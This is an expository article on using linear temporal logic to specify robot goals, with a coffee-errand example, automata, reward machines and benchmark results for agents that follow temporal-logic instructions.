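# Temporal logic as a language for robot goals, and what happens when the stated goal is not the intended one

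## Tasks that depend on history, and the logic used to state them

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how the truth of simple statements changes over time. Its formulas combine statements such as "the robot is in the kitchen" with operators for *next*, *eventually*, *always* and *until*, and each formula is true or false of a whole sequence of events. Computer scientists began using LTL in the 1970s to reason about programs. Since the 2000s, roboticists have used it to write tasks as formulas. A planner then looks for behaviour that makes the formula true. "Planner" here means any procedure that turns a stated goal into behaviour, whether by search, synthesis or learning.

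Requests to a robot often concern order and memory, such as doing one task before another, answering the door whenever the bell rings, or never entering a certain room. The robot's state at the end of the day is not enough to determine whether it complied. A temporal logic formula can cover the whole day and specify exactly which behaviours count as success, but these may not be the behaviours the person wanted. The intended task is what the person wanted, and the stated goal is what the planner receives. A specification error is a difference between the two that changes which behaviours count as success.

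An office robot moves between a corridor, a kitchen, an office and a lab. Someone tells it to fetch coffee from the kitchen, bring it to the office and stay out of the lab. Even this simple errand depends on history.

### Decision processes and rewards

The standard model of a robot that must choose actions under uncertainty is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. For the errand, the states could be the four places and the actions the moves between them. A move from the corridor to the kitchen might succeed 95 times in 100 and otherwise leave the robot where it was. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached that state.

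A reward function R supplies the aim. It attaches a number R(s) to being in state s (many writers let it depend on the action as well). A run of the robot then yields rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and their weighted sum is the return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 to the return. A γ below 1 also keeps the sum finite when the run never ends.

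A policy π is a rule for acting: π(s) is the action the robot takes in state s. Because actions can turn out in several ways, a policy has an expected return, and the expected return from state s is the value V(s). It satisfies an equation that links each state to its successors:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′), summing over all s′.

The value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted average value of the states the policy leads to next. An optimal policy has the highest possible value at every state. The usual solution methods rely on the fact, restated in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018), that when the run has no fixed end, some optimal policy depends only on the current state.

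### When the reward depends on the past

In this model, the states of the coffee errand are the four places. From the corridor, the robot should go to the kitchen if it has not been there yet, and to the office if it has. A policy based only on the robot's current place has to treat both cases alike. The reward has the same problem, because a robot that earns ten points for being in the office earns them even if it never went to the kitchen.

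A reward is Markovian if it is a function of the current state, or of the current state and action. It is non-Markovian if it is a function of the history, the finite sequence of states so far. In symbols, a Markovian reward on states is a function R: S → ℝ, and a non-Markovian reward is a function R: S* → ℝ, where S* is the set of all finite sequences of states. A non-Markovian task is one whose success depends on the history. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996), which brought the problem into planning under uncertainty, uses the example of rewarding a coffee delivery only if somebody has asked for coffee. Brafman and colleagues add the example of a robot that may enter a restricted area only after it has obtained permission.

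Whether a reward is Markovian depends on what the states record. Brafman and colleagues show this with the coffee request: once the state includes the fact that a "bring-coffee" command has come in, a reward for bringing coffee in such a state is Markovian, and it rewards exactly the same behaviour as before. Similarly, if each state in the errand also records whether the robot has been in the kitchen, the corridor before the kitchen and the corridor after it become two states. A policy can then send the robot different ways from them, and the ten points can go to the state "in the office, has been in the kitchen". The building and the errand are unchanged. So a task is non-Markovian only relative to a choice of states, and the claim that no reward on the current state can express it depends on that choice too.

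If the right extra fact always cures the problem, it may seem odd that anyone needed a logic. One trouble is cost. Each yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so ten of them can turn the 4 places into 4,096 states, and the work of solving an MDP grows with that number. The other is that somebody has to find the facts. Recording the entire history would always suffice, but there is no limit to the number of histories, and Bacchus and colleagues remark that finding a small sufficient record by hand takes real ingenuity. They proposed to state the rewarded behaviour in a temporal logic and let an algorithm work out what the robot must remember. (The modern version of that algorithm builds an automaton, a finite machine that reads the history step by step.)

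Writing the condition down formally also showed how many different tasks nearly the same English sentence can describe. Suppose the robot should "reach the goal". Rewarding it at every moment the goal holds gives it a reason to stay there. Rewarding it only the first time is a different task, and so is rewarding it at most once every k steps. For tasks that involve requests, Bacchus and colleagues distinguish a reward for every delivery that follows a request from a reward for only the first such delivery, and both from a reward that lapses after k steps. They also make the reward shrink with delay by combining three overlapping conditions, worth r₁, r₂ and r₃. A delivery one step after the request earns all three, a delivery after two steps earns r₂ + r₃, and one after three steps earns r₃ alone.

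### The operators and what they mean

LTL formulas are built from atomic propositions, statements that are true or false at each moment. The errand uses three: k for "the robot is in the kitchen", o for "the robot is in the office" and l for "the robot is in the lab". A labelling function L gives, for each state, the set of propositions that are true there. So L(kitchen) = {k}, and L(corridor) = ∅, the empty set, because none of the three is true there. As the robot moves, it produces a trace, the sequence σ₀σ₁σ₂… of these sets. A robot that goes from the corridor to the kitchen, back to the corridor and on to the office produces ∅ {k} ∅ {o}.

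All LTL formulas are built from atomic propositions, the connectives ¬ (not) and ∧ (and), and the operators X and U. The other symbols are abbreviations. The table defines each symbol at position i of an infinite trace, in the form used in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026).

| Formula | Reading | True at position i when |
|---|---|---|
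| a | a holds now | a is in σᵢ |
| ¬φ | not φ | φ is false at i |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ | both are true at i |
| X φ | next φ | φ is true at i + 1 |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at some j ≥ i, and φ is true at every position from i up to but not including j |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true at some j ≥ i (short for *true* U φ) |
| G φ | always φ | φ is true at every j ≥ i (short for ¬F¬φ) |

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at position 0. "Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) are defined from ¬ and ∧ in the usual way.

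The present counts as part of the future in this logic, so F o is already true of a robot that is in the office now. φ U ψ requires that ψ eventually happen, which the English word "until" often does not. For example, "wait here until I call" does not guarantee a call. If ψ is already true, φ never has to hold.

The order of the symbols also matters, and specialists have made mistakes with it in print. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi define *until* correctly in symbols but swap its two halves when they explain it in words. Tumova and colleagues want a robot to stay off an epoxy floor but write ¬G epoxy. By their definitions, this requires only that the robot be off the epoxy at least once. To keep it off the epoxy at all times, the formula should be G ¬epoxy.

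The meaning of "next" also depends on when a new position in the trace begins. In an MDP, a trace naturally has one position per step, but a real robot moves continuously, so somebody has to choose a convention. Tumova and colleagues start a new position whenever the set of true propositions changes. They mention that one could also start whenever the robot enters a new grid cell, or at fixed time intervals. One of their requirements, G(kitchen → X room), is meant to send the robot to the meeting room right after each visit to the kitchen, and it does so under their convention. If the trace instead has one position per second, a robot that spends two seconds in the kitchen breaks the rule, because the position after the first "kitchen" is another "kitchen".

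### The errand as a formula

In LTL the errand becomes

F(k ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬l.

F o is true at any moment when the robot is in the office or will be there later. So k ∧ F o is true at a moment when the robot is in the kitchen and will later be in the office, and F(k ∧ F o) requires such a moment to occur. G ¬l requires the robot to be outside the lab at every moment.

Here are four short traces. In each the robot stays where it ends up, so the last set repeats for ever.

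| Trace | F(k ∧ F o) | G ¬l | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ∅ {k} ∅ {o} | true | true | true |
| B: ∅ {o} ∅ {k} | false | true | false |
| C: ∅ {k} {l} {o} | true | false | false |
| D: ∅ {o} ∅ {k} ∅ {o} | true | true | true |

In trace A the robot is in the kitchen at position 1 and in the office at position 3, and l never appears. In trace B it is in the kitchen only from position 3 onwards and never visits the office after that. Its office visit at position 1 was too early to count. In trace C the robot visits the rooms in the right order but takes a short cut through the lab, and nothing it does later can undo that violation.

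In trace D, the robot looks in at the office, goes to the kitchen and comes back. This satisfies F(k ∧ F o), which requires an office visit after the kitchen but does not rule out one before it. Whether the earlier visit matters depends on the intended task. Someone in a meeting, for example, may not want a robot to come in with nothing and leave again. Adding the condition ¬o U k, "not in the office until in the kitchen", forbids the earlier visit, and trace D then fails.

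This repair doesn't work if the robot starts in the office, for example because its charging dock is there. At position 0, o is then true and k is false, so no behaviour can satisfy ¬o U k. The weaker formula o U (¬o U k) allows the robot to start with a stay in the office, but once it leaves, it may not return before reaching the kitchen. Trace D, which begins in the corridor, still violates this formula.

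The original formula leaves other things open too. It has no deadline, so a robot that first idles in the corridor for a thousand steps satisfies it just as well as one that sets off at once. After the delivery, the robot may go anywhere except the lab. The formula also doesn't require the robot to carry coffee, because the proposition k is true whenever the robot is in the kitchen. A robot that enters the kitchen, leaves with nothing and then drives to the office satisfies the formula.

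### Common patterns for robots

Most robot tasks in LTL combine a few patterns. The table draws on the lists in Tumova and colleagues and in *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Dynamic Robots*, by Fainekos, Girard and colleagues.

| Pattern | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | F a | a happens at least once |
| Avoid | G ¬b | b never happens |
| Reach while avoiding | ¬b U a | a happens, with no b before it |
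| Cover | F a ∧ F b ∧ F c | each happens, in any order |
| Sequence | F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F c)) | a, then b, then c, with anything in between |
| Strict order | (¬c U b) ∧ (¬b U a) | no b before a, and no c before b |
| Patrol | GF a | a keeps happening, for ever |
| Settle | FG a | from some point on, a holds for good |
| Response | G(p → F q) | every p has a q at the same moment or later |

Neighbouring rows can differ more than their names suggest. Under ¬b U a, the ban on b ends as soon as the robot reaches a, whereas the errand's G ¬l bans l forever. Tumova and colleagues describe their strict-order formula as a, then b, then c, but by the definition of *until* it guarantees only a and b. It keeps c from happening too soon but does not require c to happen at all, so a person who wants all three has to add F c. In the response pattern, a single q can answer any number of earlier p's, so one coffee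 delivery after three requests satisfies the formula.

*Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* (Camacho, Chen and colleagues, 2018) combines two formula patterns for an assistive robot that should ensure a patient takes medicine after lunch: F medicine ∧ (¬medicine U lunch). The patient must take the medicine at some point, but not before lunch. A check by hand shows that the formula also holds if the patient takes the medicine four times that afternoon.

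Patrol and settle use the same two operators in opposite orders. GF a means that at every moment, a will hold again later, so the robot may leave as often as it likes provided it always returns. FG a means that at some point the robot arrives and never leaves again. The patrolling page of an online pattern catalogue hosted by TU Wien contrasts two traces for a robot that must watch over locations 1, 2 and 3. In the first, the robot wanders for a while and then repeats the round 2, 3, 1 forever, which satisfies the requirement. In the second, it visits all three locations once and then shuttles between 1 and 3. This violates the requirement because the robot never returns to location 2, although it would satisfy F, which requires only a single visit.

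Patterns nest. Fainekos, Girard and colleagues work with a robot that has to visit area 2, then area 3, then area 4, and finally return to area 1 and stay there, keeping clear of areas 2 and 3 on the way back. Writing aₙ for "in area n", and leaving out a clause that keeps the robot inside its workspace, their formula is

F(a₂ ∧ F(a₃ ∧ F(a₄ ∧ ((¬a₂ ∧ ¬a₃) U G a₁)))).

The outer layers are the sequence pattern. The innermost part is "reach while avoiding", but its goal is G a₁, which means staying at a₁ permanently.

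Collections of such patterns save people from writing formulas from scratch. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi and Tsigkanos, 2021) describes a catalogue based on 245 mission requirements from the robotics literature, with a tool that generates the formulas. Its evaluation covered 441 real-world requirements and 1,251 mission specifications, which is decent evidence that a small set of patterns can express many missions.

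### Safety and liveness

The errand combines two kinds of requirement. Staying out of the lab is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happen, while a liveness property, such as delivering the coffee, requires that something good eventually happen. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) credits this distinction to a 1977 paper by Leslie Lamport and makes it exact, treating a property as a set of infinite sequences of states.

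- P is a safety property if every sequence that violates P has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning whatever has some continuation that satisfies P.

G ¬l is a safety property because once the robot enters the lab, nothing it does later can satisfy the formula. F(k ∧ F o) is a liveness property because, however long the robot has taken, it could still go to the kitchen and then to the office. The definition ranges over all sequences of states, including ones the robot cannot physically produce, so the delivery still counts as possible even if someone has locked the kitchen.

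Whether a property counts as a "safety" property in this sense doesn't depend on whether it concerns harm. For example, a rule that the robot must never enter the canteen before noon is a safety property, but "the robot eventually puts out the fire" is not.

Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider give the example of *until*, where ¬b U a combines the safety property "no b before a" with the liveness property "a happens". They also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given any property P, let C be the set of sequences whose every finite beginning can be continued into a sequence in P. C is a safety property, and it contains P. Let Q be the set of sequences that are in P or outside C. The sequences in both C and Q are exactly those in P. Q is a liveness property because any finite beginning can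 be continued into a sequence in Q. If it can be continued into P, that continuation is in Q. If it cannot, all its continuations lie outside C and are therefore in Q.

The distinction limits what an observer can learn by watching. Footage from a camera in the lab doorway can show that the robot violated G ¬l, but no finite amount of footage can prove that the robot will never go in. A single delivery proves that F(k ∧ F o) is satisfied, but no delay, however long, proves that it is violated. Finite footage can neither confirm nor refute a patrol goal such as GF a.

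### Finite traces and continuous signals

Most errands end, and LTLf is a version of LTL for such tasks, interpreted over finite traces. The syntax is the same, but "always" runs only to the last position, and X φ is false there because there is no next position. As De Giacomo and Vardi point out, this substantially changes the meaning of some familiar formulas. On an infinite trace, GF a requires a to be true infinitely often. On a finite trace, it requires a to be true at or after every position, including the last, which is equivalent to a being true at the end. FG a means the same thing on a finite trace, so patrol and settle become indistinguishable, and neither means what its name suggests. Response keeps its meaning because the implication separates the two operators. The finite reading is convenient for the coffee errand. If the run stops at the delivery, a finite trace determines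 whether both halves of the formula hold, and G ¬l covers only the time up to that point.

*Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for quantities that vary continuously. STL uses comparisons such as "the distance to the router is at most 10 metres" in place of atomic propositions, and its operators can carry explicit time limits, so F[0,300] o means "in the office within 300 seconds". A typical requirement, from a later paper by Maler and Ničković, is that whenever a trigger fires, a signal x must come within 1 of zero in at most 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300. STL also has a numerical degree of satisfaction, called robustness. For "always within 10 metres of the router", robustness is the smallest margin along the way, so a robot that gets as far as 9 metres from the router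 scores 1, and one that gets as far as 12 metres scores −2. For "eventually", robustness is the largest margin.

### From programs to robots

*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) brought temporal logic to computing. Until then, a correct program had usually meant one that halts with the right output. That definition does not suit an operating system, which is supposed to run without halting. Pnueli wanted to prove that such a program eventually answers every request, and he borrowed from tense logic, a branch of philosophical logic that deals with past and future. His system had only F and G, without *next* or *until*, but that was enough to express the response pattern, which he wrote as G(p ⊃ Fq), with ⊃ for "if … then". Pnueli briefly noted that his general model of a system that changes in discrete steps also fits programs that drive robots, but all his examples were about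 software.

Bacchus and colleagues applied the idea to planning in 1996. They used operators that describe the past, such as "once" and "since", in place of "eventually" and "until", because they held that a robot should earn rewards for what has happened, not for what may happen later. Most later work on history-dependent rewards has returned to the future operators, which Brafman and colleagues report people find more natural for stating what they want.

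Roboticists came to temporal logic through motion planning. The classical problem there is to get from a starting point to a goal without leaving a permitted region, and the well-developed methods for solving it don't handle several goals that must be reached in a certain order. Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas (2005), in *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Mobile Robots*, divided the robot's surroundings into a finite number of cells and used model checkers, which are tools for verifying software and hardware, to find a sequence of cells that satisfied a temporal formula. They then turned the sequence into continuous motion that was guaranteed to satisfy the same formula. Two papers extended this work at the end of the decade. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, handled robots whose task depends on what they sense along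 the way. The paper by Fainekos, Girard and colleagues dealt with robots too heavy or fast to change speed at once. Its method plans for a simpler robot, computes how far the real one can stray from that plan, and tightens the formula so that the real robot satisfies the original formula even when it strays.

Rewards from temporal formulas are now an active subject in reinforcement learning, where a robot learns a policy from trial and error. A true-or-false formula gives the learner no credit for getting close. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) therefore replaces the two truth values of LTLf with a graded scale, so that the robot receives a steady stream of rewards during training. The method needs only a labelling function from the environment. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) observe in *DeepDFA* that most work in the area assumes this function is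 given and error-free. They instead train a neural network to learn it, using the formula as part of the evidence for what its symbols mean.

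## How a formula becomes robot behaviour

A planner usually turns a formula into behaviour in three stages. It translates the formula into an automaton, then combines the automaton with the MDP to form the product, a larger MDP whose states also track progress on the formula. Finally, it finds a policy that is likely to satisfy the formula, either by searching the product or by learning in it through trial and error. The first two stages are mechanical, and most recent research concerns the third.

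### From formula to automaton

An automaton has a finite set Q of states, a starting state, a transition function δ and some accepting states. It reads a trace one position at a time. If it is in state q and the next set of true propositions is σ, it moves to state δ(q, σ). It accepts a finite trace if it is in an accepting state after the last position.

One way to find the states is to rewrite the formula after every step so that only the unfinished part remains. This rewriting is known as progression, and Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*, used it to train one agent on several tasks. An atomic proposition becomes true if it is in σ and false if it is not. The main rule is the one for *until*:

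prog(σ, φ U ψ) = prog(σ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σ, φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

Either ψ holds now, or φ holds now and the whole *until* formula carries over to the next step. The rules for the other two operators follow from this one. F φ becomes prog(σ, φ) ∨ F φ, and G φ becomes prog(σ, φ) ∧ G φ.

The errand's formula was F(k ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬l. In the corridor, where σ is empty, progression leaves it unchanged. In the kitchen, k becomes true and the first half turns into F o ∨ F(k ∧ F o). The second alternative implies the first, so this simplifies to F o. The whole formula is now F o ∧ G ¬l, which means get to the office and stay out of the lab. At the office, F o becomes true and only G ¬l is left. If the robot enters the lab at any stage, the whole formula becomes false. Progression produces no other formulas, so the automaton needs four states.

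| State | What remains | Reads ∅ | Reads {k} | Reads {o} | Reads {l} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | F(k ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬l | stays | coffee in hand | stays | failed |
| Coffee in hand | F o ∧ G ¬l | stays | stays | delivered | failed |
| Delivered | G ¬l | stays | stays | stays | failed |
| Failed | false | stays | stays | stays | stays |

"Delivered" is the only accepting state. A trace that stops there satisfies the formula, because G ¬l is true of an empty remainder, while F o is not. Of the four traces in the earlier table, A and D end in "delivered", B ends in "coffee in hand" and C in "failed". The robot may not actually have coffee in the "coffee in hand" state, since k records only a visit to the kitchen.

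### How large the automaton can get

Brafman and colleagues give a general algorithm for finite traces that builds an automaton in which each state is a set of subformulas still to be satisfied. A formula with n subformulas has at most 2ⁿ such sets. The automaton is nondeterministic, so one input may allow several next states, and it accepts if some sequence of choices ends in an accepting state. A robot can't use this automaton as its memory, because what has already happened must determine the memory's state. The standard conversion to a deterministic automaton creates one new state for each set of old states, which raises the bound to 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For n = 5, the two bounds are 32 and about 4.3 billion.

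Exponential growth can come from ordinary requests. To check that a robot has visited ten rooms in any order, the automaton must record which rooms the robot has visited so far, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. If the order is fixed, the automaton needs only 11 states, one for each number of rooms completed from zero to ten.

The doubly exponential bound is a worst case. Brafman and colleagues note that the deterministic automaton is usually manageable in size, and that an algorithm can reduce it to its unique smallest form in polynomial time. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, also point to translation tools that work well in practice.

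### The product

A state of the product is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the world and q a state of the automaton. When the robot acts, the world changes with its usual probabilities and the automaton reads the label of the new state:

P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

(Brafman and colleagues feed in the label of the state the robot is leaving, so their automaton runs one step behind.)

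In a building with 20 locations, including one kitchen, one office and one lab, the product has 20 × 4 = 80 states. Five can never occur: the kitchen with "no coffee yet", the office with "coffee in hand", and the lab with anything except "failed". That leaves 75. If the run ends as soon as the robot delivers or fails, only 38 remain, 18 for each of the two unfinished stages plus one for each ending.

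The four-place building shows why the extra states are useful if we add the condition ¬o U k, which forbids an office visit before the kitchen. This changes one entry in the automaton's table: "no coffee yet" now goes to "failed" on reading {o}. Suppose the robot starts in the corridor and its policy is memoryless, meaning that it depends only on where the robot is. The robot never delivers if it always goes from the corridor to the kitchen, and it fails at once if it always goes to the office. If it instead chooses at random each time, taking the kitchen with probability p and the office otherwise, it succeeds whenever its first choice is the kitchen, which happens with probability p. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 or 0.999 therefore improves its chances, but at p = 1 it never delivers. No memoryless policy is best, because there is always another that does better.

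In the product, the robot goes to the kitchen from (corridor, no coffee yet) and to the office from (corridor, coffee in hand), and it succeeds with probability 1. This policy has no memory of its own either, because the automaton's state records whether the robot has picked up the coffee.

In general, the product is an ordinary MDP, and a reward for entering "delivered" is Markovian there, so some optimal policy depends only on the current product state. Brafman and colleagues prove that the product is equivalent to the original problem, in that each run in the world corresponds to exactly one run in the product, with the same probability and rewards. To use the policy, the robot runs the automaton as it moves and looks up the action for the current pair of world state and automaton state. By a theorem that goes back to Bacchus and colleagues, a policy optimal in the product is also optimal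 in the original world, even compared with policies that use the full history.

Standard methods can then solve the product. Suppose all moves succeed, the robot earns 1 on delivery, the run ends there, and γ is 0.9. The value of (corridor, coffee in hand) is 0.9, since delivery is one step away. The value of (corridor, no coffee yet) is 0.9³ = 0.729. In larger worlds a planner can avoid listing every pair by generating only those the robot can reach. A learning robot need not construct the product at all. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DEEPLTL*, simply update the automaton's state after each step. (All this assumes that chance alone decides how actions turn out; against surroundings that act for themselves, the planner has to solve a game.)

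### Goals that never end

A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite trace if its run visits accepting states infinitely often. A patrol needs a condition like this, based on what keeps happening, because its trace has no last position at which to check for an accepting state, and no finite part of the trace settles whether GF a is true.

For a patrol between kitchen and office, GF k ∧ GF o, three states are enough: "kitchen next", "office next" and "round complete". Only "round complete" is accepting, and the automaton starts another round from there. If a robot makes a thousand rounds and then stays in the office forever, the run visits "round complete" only a thousand times, so the robot violates the formula. The errand's automaton also works unchanged on infinite traces. Its run can leave "delivered" only for "failed", and it never returns from there, so a run that visits "delivered" infinitely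 often must stay there once it arrives.

The settle pattern, FG a, is harder. A deterministic automaton cannot detect at any point whether the robot has left a for the last time, and no deterministic Büchi automaton captures this formula. Jackermeier and Abate use an automaton that is deterministic except for jumps that read no input. For FG a, a jump leads to a state in which a must hold at every step from then on. The jump becomes an extra action in the product, so the policy chooses when to jump. If it jumps too early and a then fails, the run does not count as a success.

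A learner in this product receives a reward of 1 each time it visits an accepting state. With ordinary discounting, the policy with the highest return may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Jackermeier and Abate accept this mismatch because an alternative that ignores the delay before each visit gives the same return to a robot that reaches *a* immediately as to one that reaches it much later.

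### Reward machines

A reward machine is an automaton that outputs rewards. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it by a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of terminal states, a transition function like δ, and a function that supplies the reward. The simple version outputs a number that depends on the machine's state and the propositions true at that step, while the full version outputs a reward function for the robot to use at the current stage.

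In their example, a robot in a grid of offices must fetch a cup of coffee and deliver it without breaking any decorations. The reward machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the robot picks up the coffee. Reaching the office from u₁ yields a reward of 1 and ends the run. Breaking a decoration in either state ends the run with no reward. A reward machine with one state can express any Markovian reward. With more states, it can express rewards that depend on the history, as long as a finite set of regular expressions is enough to sort the histories. It cannot keep an unlimited count of visits to a place.

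People can write a reward machine by hand or compile it from a formula. *LTL and Beyond* translates the formula into a deterministic automaton, then attaches rewards to the automaton's transitions. Several variants of LTL, as well as regular expressions, translate into the same format, so one learning algorithm can work for all of them. For the errand over finite traces, the transition from "coffee in hand" to "delivered" earns a reward of 1 and every other transition earns 0.

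Someone still has to decide when the robot receives its reward. In their 2018 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues gave the reward once, at the step where the formula first became true. Brafman and colleagues give it at every step at which the trace so far satisfies the formula, so a robot that has delivered its coffee keeps receiving reward as long as it stays out of the lab. They also describe a third scheme, which adds a "stop" action and rewards only the completed run. The choice can affect which behaviour is optimal. If a robot can satisfy two formulas at different times but never together, it can collect both rewards when they are given at every step, but only one when they are given at the end.

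The machine helps the learner because the learner can see how it is structured. If the robot walks from the corridor to the office without coffee, it earns nothing, but the learner can work out from the machine that the same walk with coffee would have earned 1. It can then use that one walk to update its estimates for both cases. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this counterfactual reasoning.

Reward shaping addresses scarce rewards by adding bonuses for progress. In the standard method, which Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999, each state gets a potential Φ, and a move from q to q′ earns a bonus of γΦ(q′) − Φ(q). The automaton's states are a natural place to put the potentials. Give "coffee in hand" a potential of 0.5 and the other three states 0, with γ = 0.9. The robot then earns 0.45 as soon as it picks up the coffee, loses 0.05 for each further step carrying it, and loses 0.5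 if it enters the lab with it. On delivery it loses 0.5 in potential and gains the reward of 1. Over any complete run the discounted bonuses add up to zero, so they can speed up learning but cannot change which policy is best. Both *Reward Machines* and *LTL and Beyond* automate shaping, and *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) builds it into the compiler for its own task language. Potentials that depend only on the automaton don't help the robot find the kitchen, because it gets no bonus until it arrives there.

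Two papers extend these methods to numbers and time. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) replaces atomic propositions with conditions such as "within distance r of the object, and the object weighs less than 10". A general-purpose solver evaluates these conditions, so people don't have to program a separate detector for each one. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) works with STL, where robustness is a score for the whole trace, so a reward based on it depends on the past. Some earlier methods handled this by storing recent states, which becomes impractical for long tasks. Bozkurt and colleagues instead use an automaton with a clock and add its locations and clock readings to the robot's state. A policy that reaches the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1.

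### Agents that follow unseen formulas

Most of this work trains a policy for a single formula, so a new formula requires training again. A smaller line of research trains one agent that can carry out formulas it has not seen before, without further training. The agent's policy takes a representation of the formula as input, and the methods differ mainly in which representation they use.

The 2018 system of Toro Icarte and colleagues learned a fixed set of tasks together and used progression to find the subtasks they shared. LTL2Action, from 2021, feeds the formula's syntax tree to a neural network and progresses the formula as the agent moves. GCRL-LTL, from 2023, learns to reach individual propositions, then searches a new formula's automaton for a good route.

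Jackermeier and Abate's DeepLTL also starts from the automaton, but its policy receives the whole route as a list of steps, each with something to reach and something to avoid. For the errand, the list begins with reaching the kitchen while avoiding the lab, then reaching the office while avoiding the lab. In training, the agent gets random lists, which grow longer as it improves. It earns 1 for completing a list and −1 for doing something forbidden. Given a new formula, the system builds the automaton, lists the paths that lead to acceptance, and follows the one the agent estimates to have the highest value. On 16 complex formulas in three simulated environments, DeepLTL succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time. It was also quicker. On one task in a grid of letters, it took 9.5 steps on average and GCRL-LTL took 25.6, though both always succeeded.

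DeepLTL describes each step by listing the sets of propositions that would move the automaton forward. Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, replace the list with a short logical formula. If those sets are {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}, the policy receives a ∧ ¬c. This approach, now called StructLTL, suits worlds where many propositions can be true at once.

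GenZ-LTL, also from 2025, gives the policy only the current step and treats whatever the agent must avoid as a hard constraint. A hand-written function also converts the agent's observation into generic features for "the thing to reach" and "the things to avoid", so going to a green zone and going to a blue zone become the same problem.

### What the benchmarks show

Until 2026, each team tested its method in its own way. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods across 19 variants of simulated navigation and robot-arm environments. In the table, the number before each arrow is the success rate on formulas like those in training. The number after it is the success rate on formulas outside that range, most of which need longer sequences of subgoals. RAD-embeddings learns numerical summaries of automata before it learns to act.

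| Method | Letter grid | Coloured zones | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% → 1% | 58% → 4% | 37% → 0% |
| GCRL-LTL | 76% → 66% | 85% → 63% | 90% → 82% |
| RAD-embeddings | 91% → 79% | 92% → 69% | 96% → 75% |
| DeepLTL | 83% → 70% | 84% → 71% | 98% → 95% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% → 94% | 98% → 96% | 100% → 100% |

LTL2Action almost completely fails on unfamiliar formulas, while RAD-embeddings, GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL lose between 3 and 23 percentage points. Safety is harder to maintain in tasks that never end. When agents in the letter grid had to keep revisiting certain letters and never touch others, GCRL-LTL touched a forbidden letter in 56% of runs, DeepLTL in 37% and GenZ-LTL in 3%.

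Guo and colleagues also gave formulas to teams of robots, using policies trained on a single robot. On tasks where the robots had to be in the same region at the same time, success rates ranged from 44% for GCRL-LTL to 69% for GenZ-LTL. The robots do not communicate, so none of the methods allows one robot to wait for another to finish its part. *SpecMAGIC* (October 2026), which is designed for teams, breaks a formula into subtasks of reaching and avoiding, and reuses what the agents learned about each. An earlier method for teams, ACC-MARL, learned its summaries from a fixed range of automata and performs less well on automata outside that range.

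GenZ-LTL handles only one step of the task at a time, although it looks close to a solution on the SpecRLBench figures. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) gives a simple example of the problem. An agent must collect a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench, depending on the formula. One-way conveyor belts lead into two rooms. Both contain a parcel, but one has the hammer and the other has the wrench. An agent that considers only "get a parcel" has no reason to prefer either room, so it can succeed at most half the time. The paper's method, SemLTL, gives the policy information about the whole automaton, and it quickly learned to choose the right room.

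Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026) included tests of foresight in a second benchmark, described in *JAXOLOTL*. They rewrote six methods in one framework, which can train ten copies of GenZ-LTL in under four minutes, compared with 13.4 hours for the original code. One test is a longer version of the conveyor problem, in which the right belt depends on a subgoal up to 32 steps further down the list. GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL scored 50%, consistent with always taking the same belt, while the other methods generally kept high success rates. In another test, entering a purple zone removes all the green zones, so the agent must stay out of purple if it will need green later. The last column below shows results for this test, and the other two show success on ordinary tasks that end.

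| Method | Robot arm | Warehouse | Purple-zone test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 4% | 34% | 44% |
| GCRL-LTL | 55% | not applicable | 67% |
| DeepLTL | 51% | 80% | 84% |
| SemLTL | 51% | 83% | 68% |
| StructLTL | 94% | 96% | 93% |
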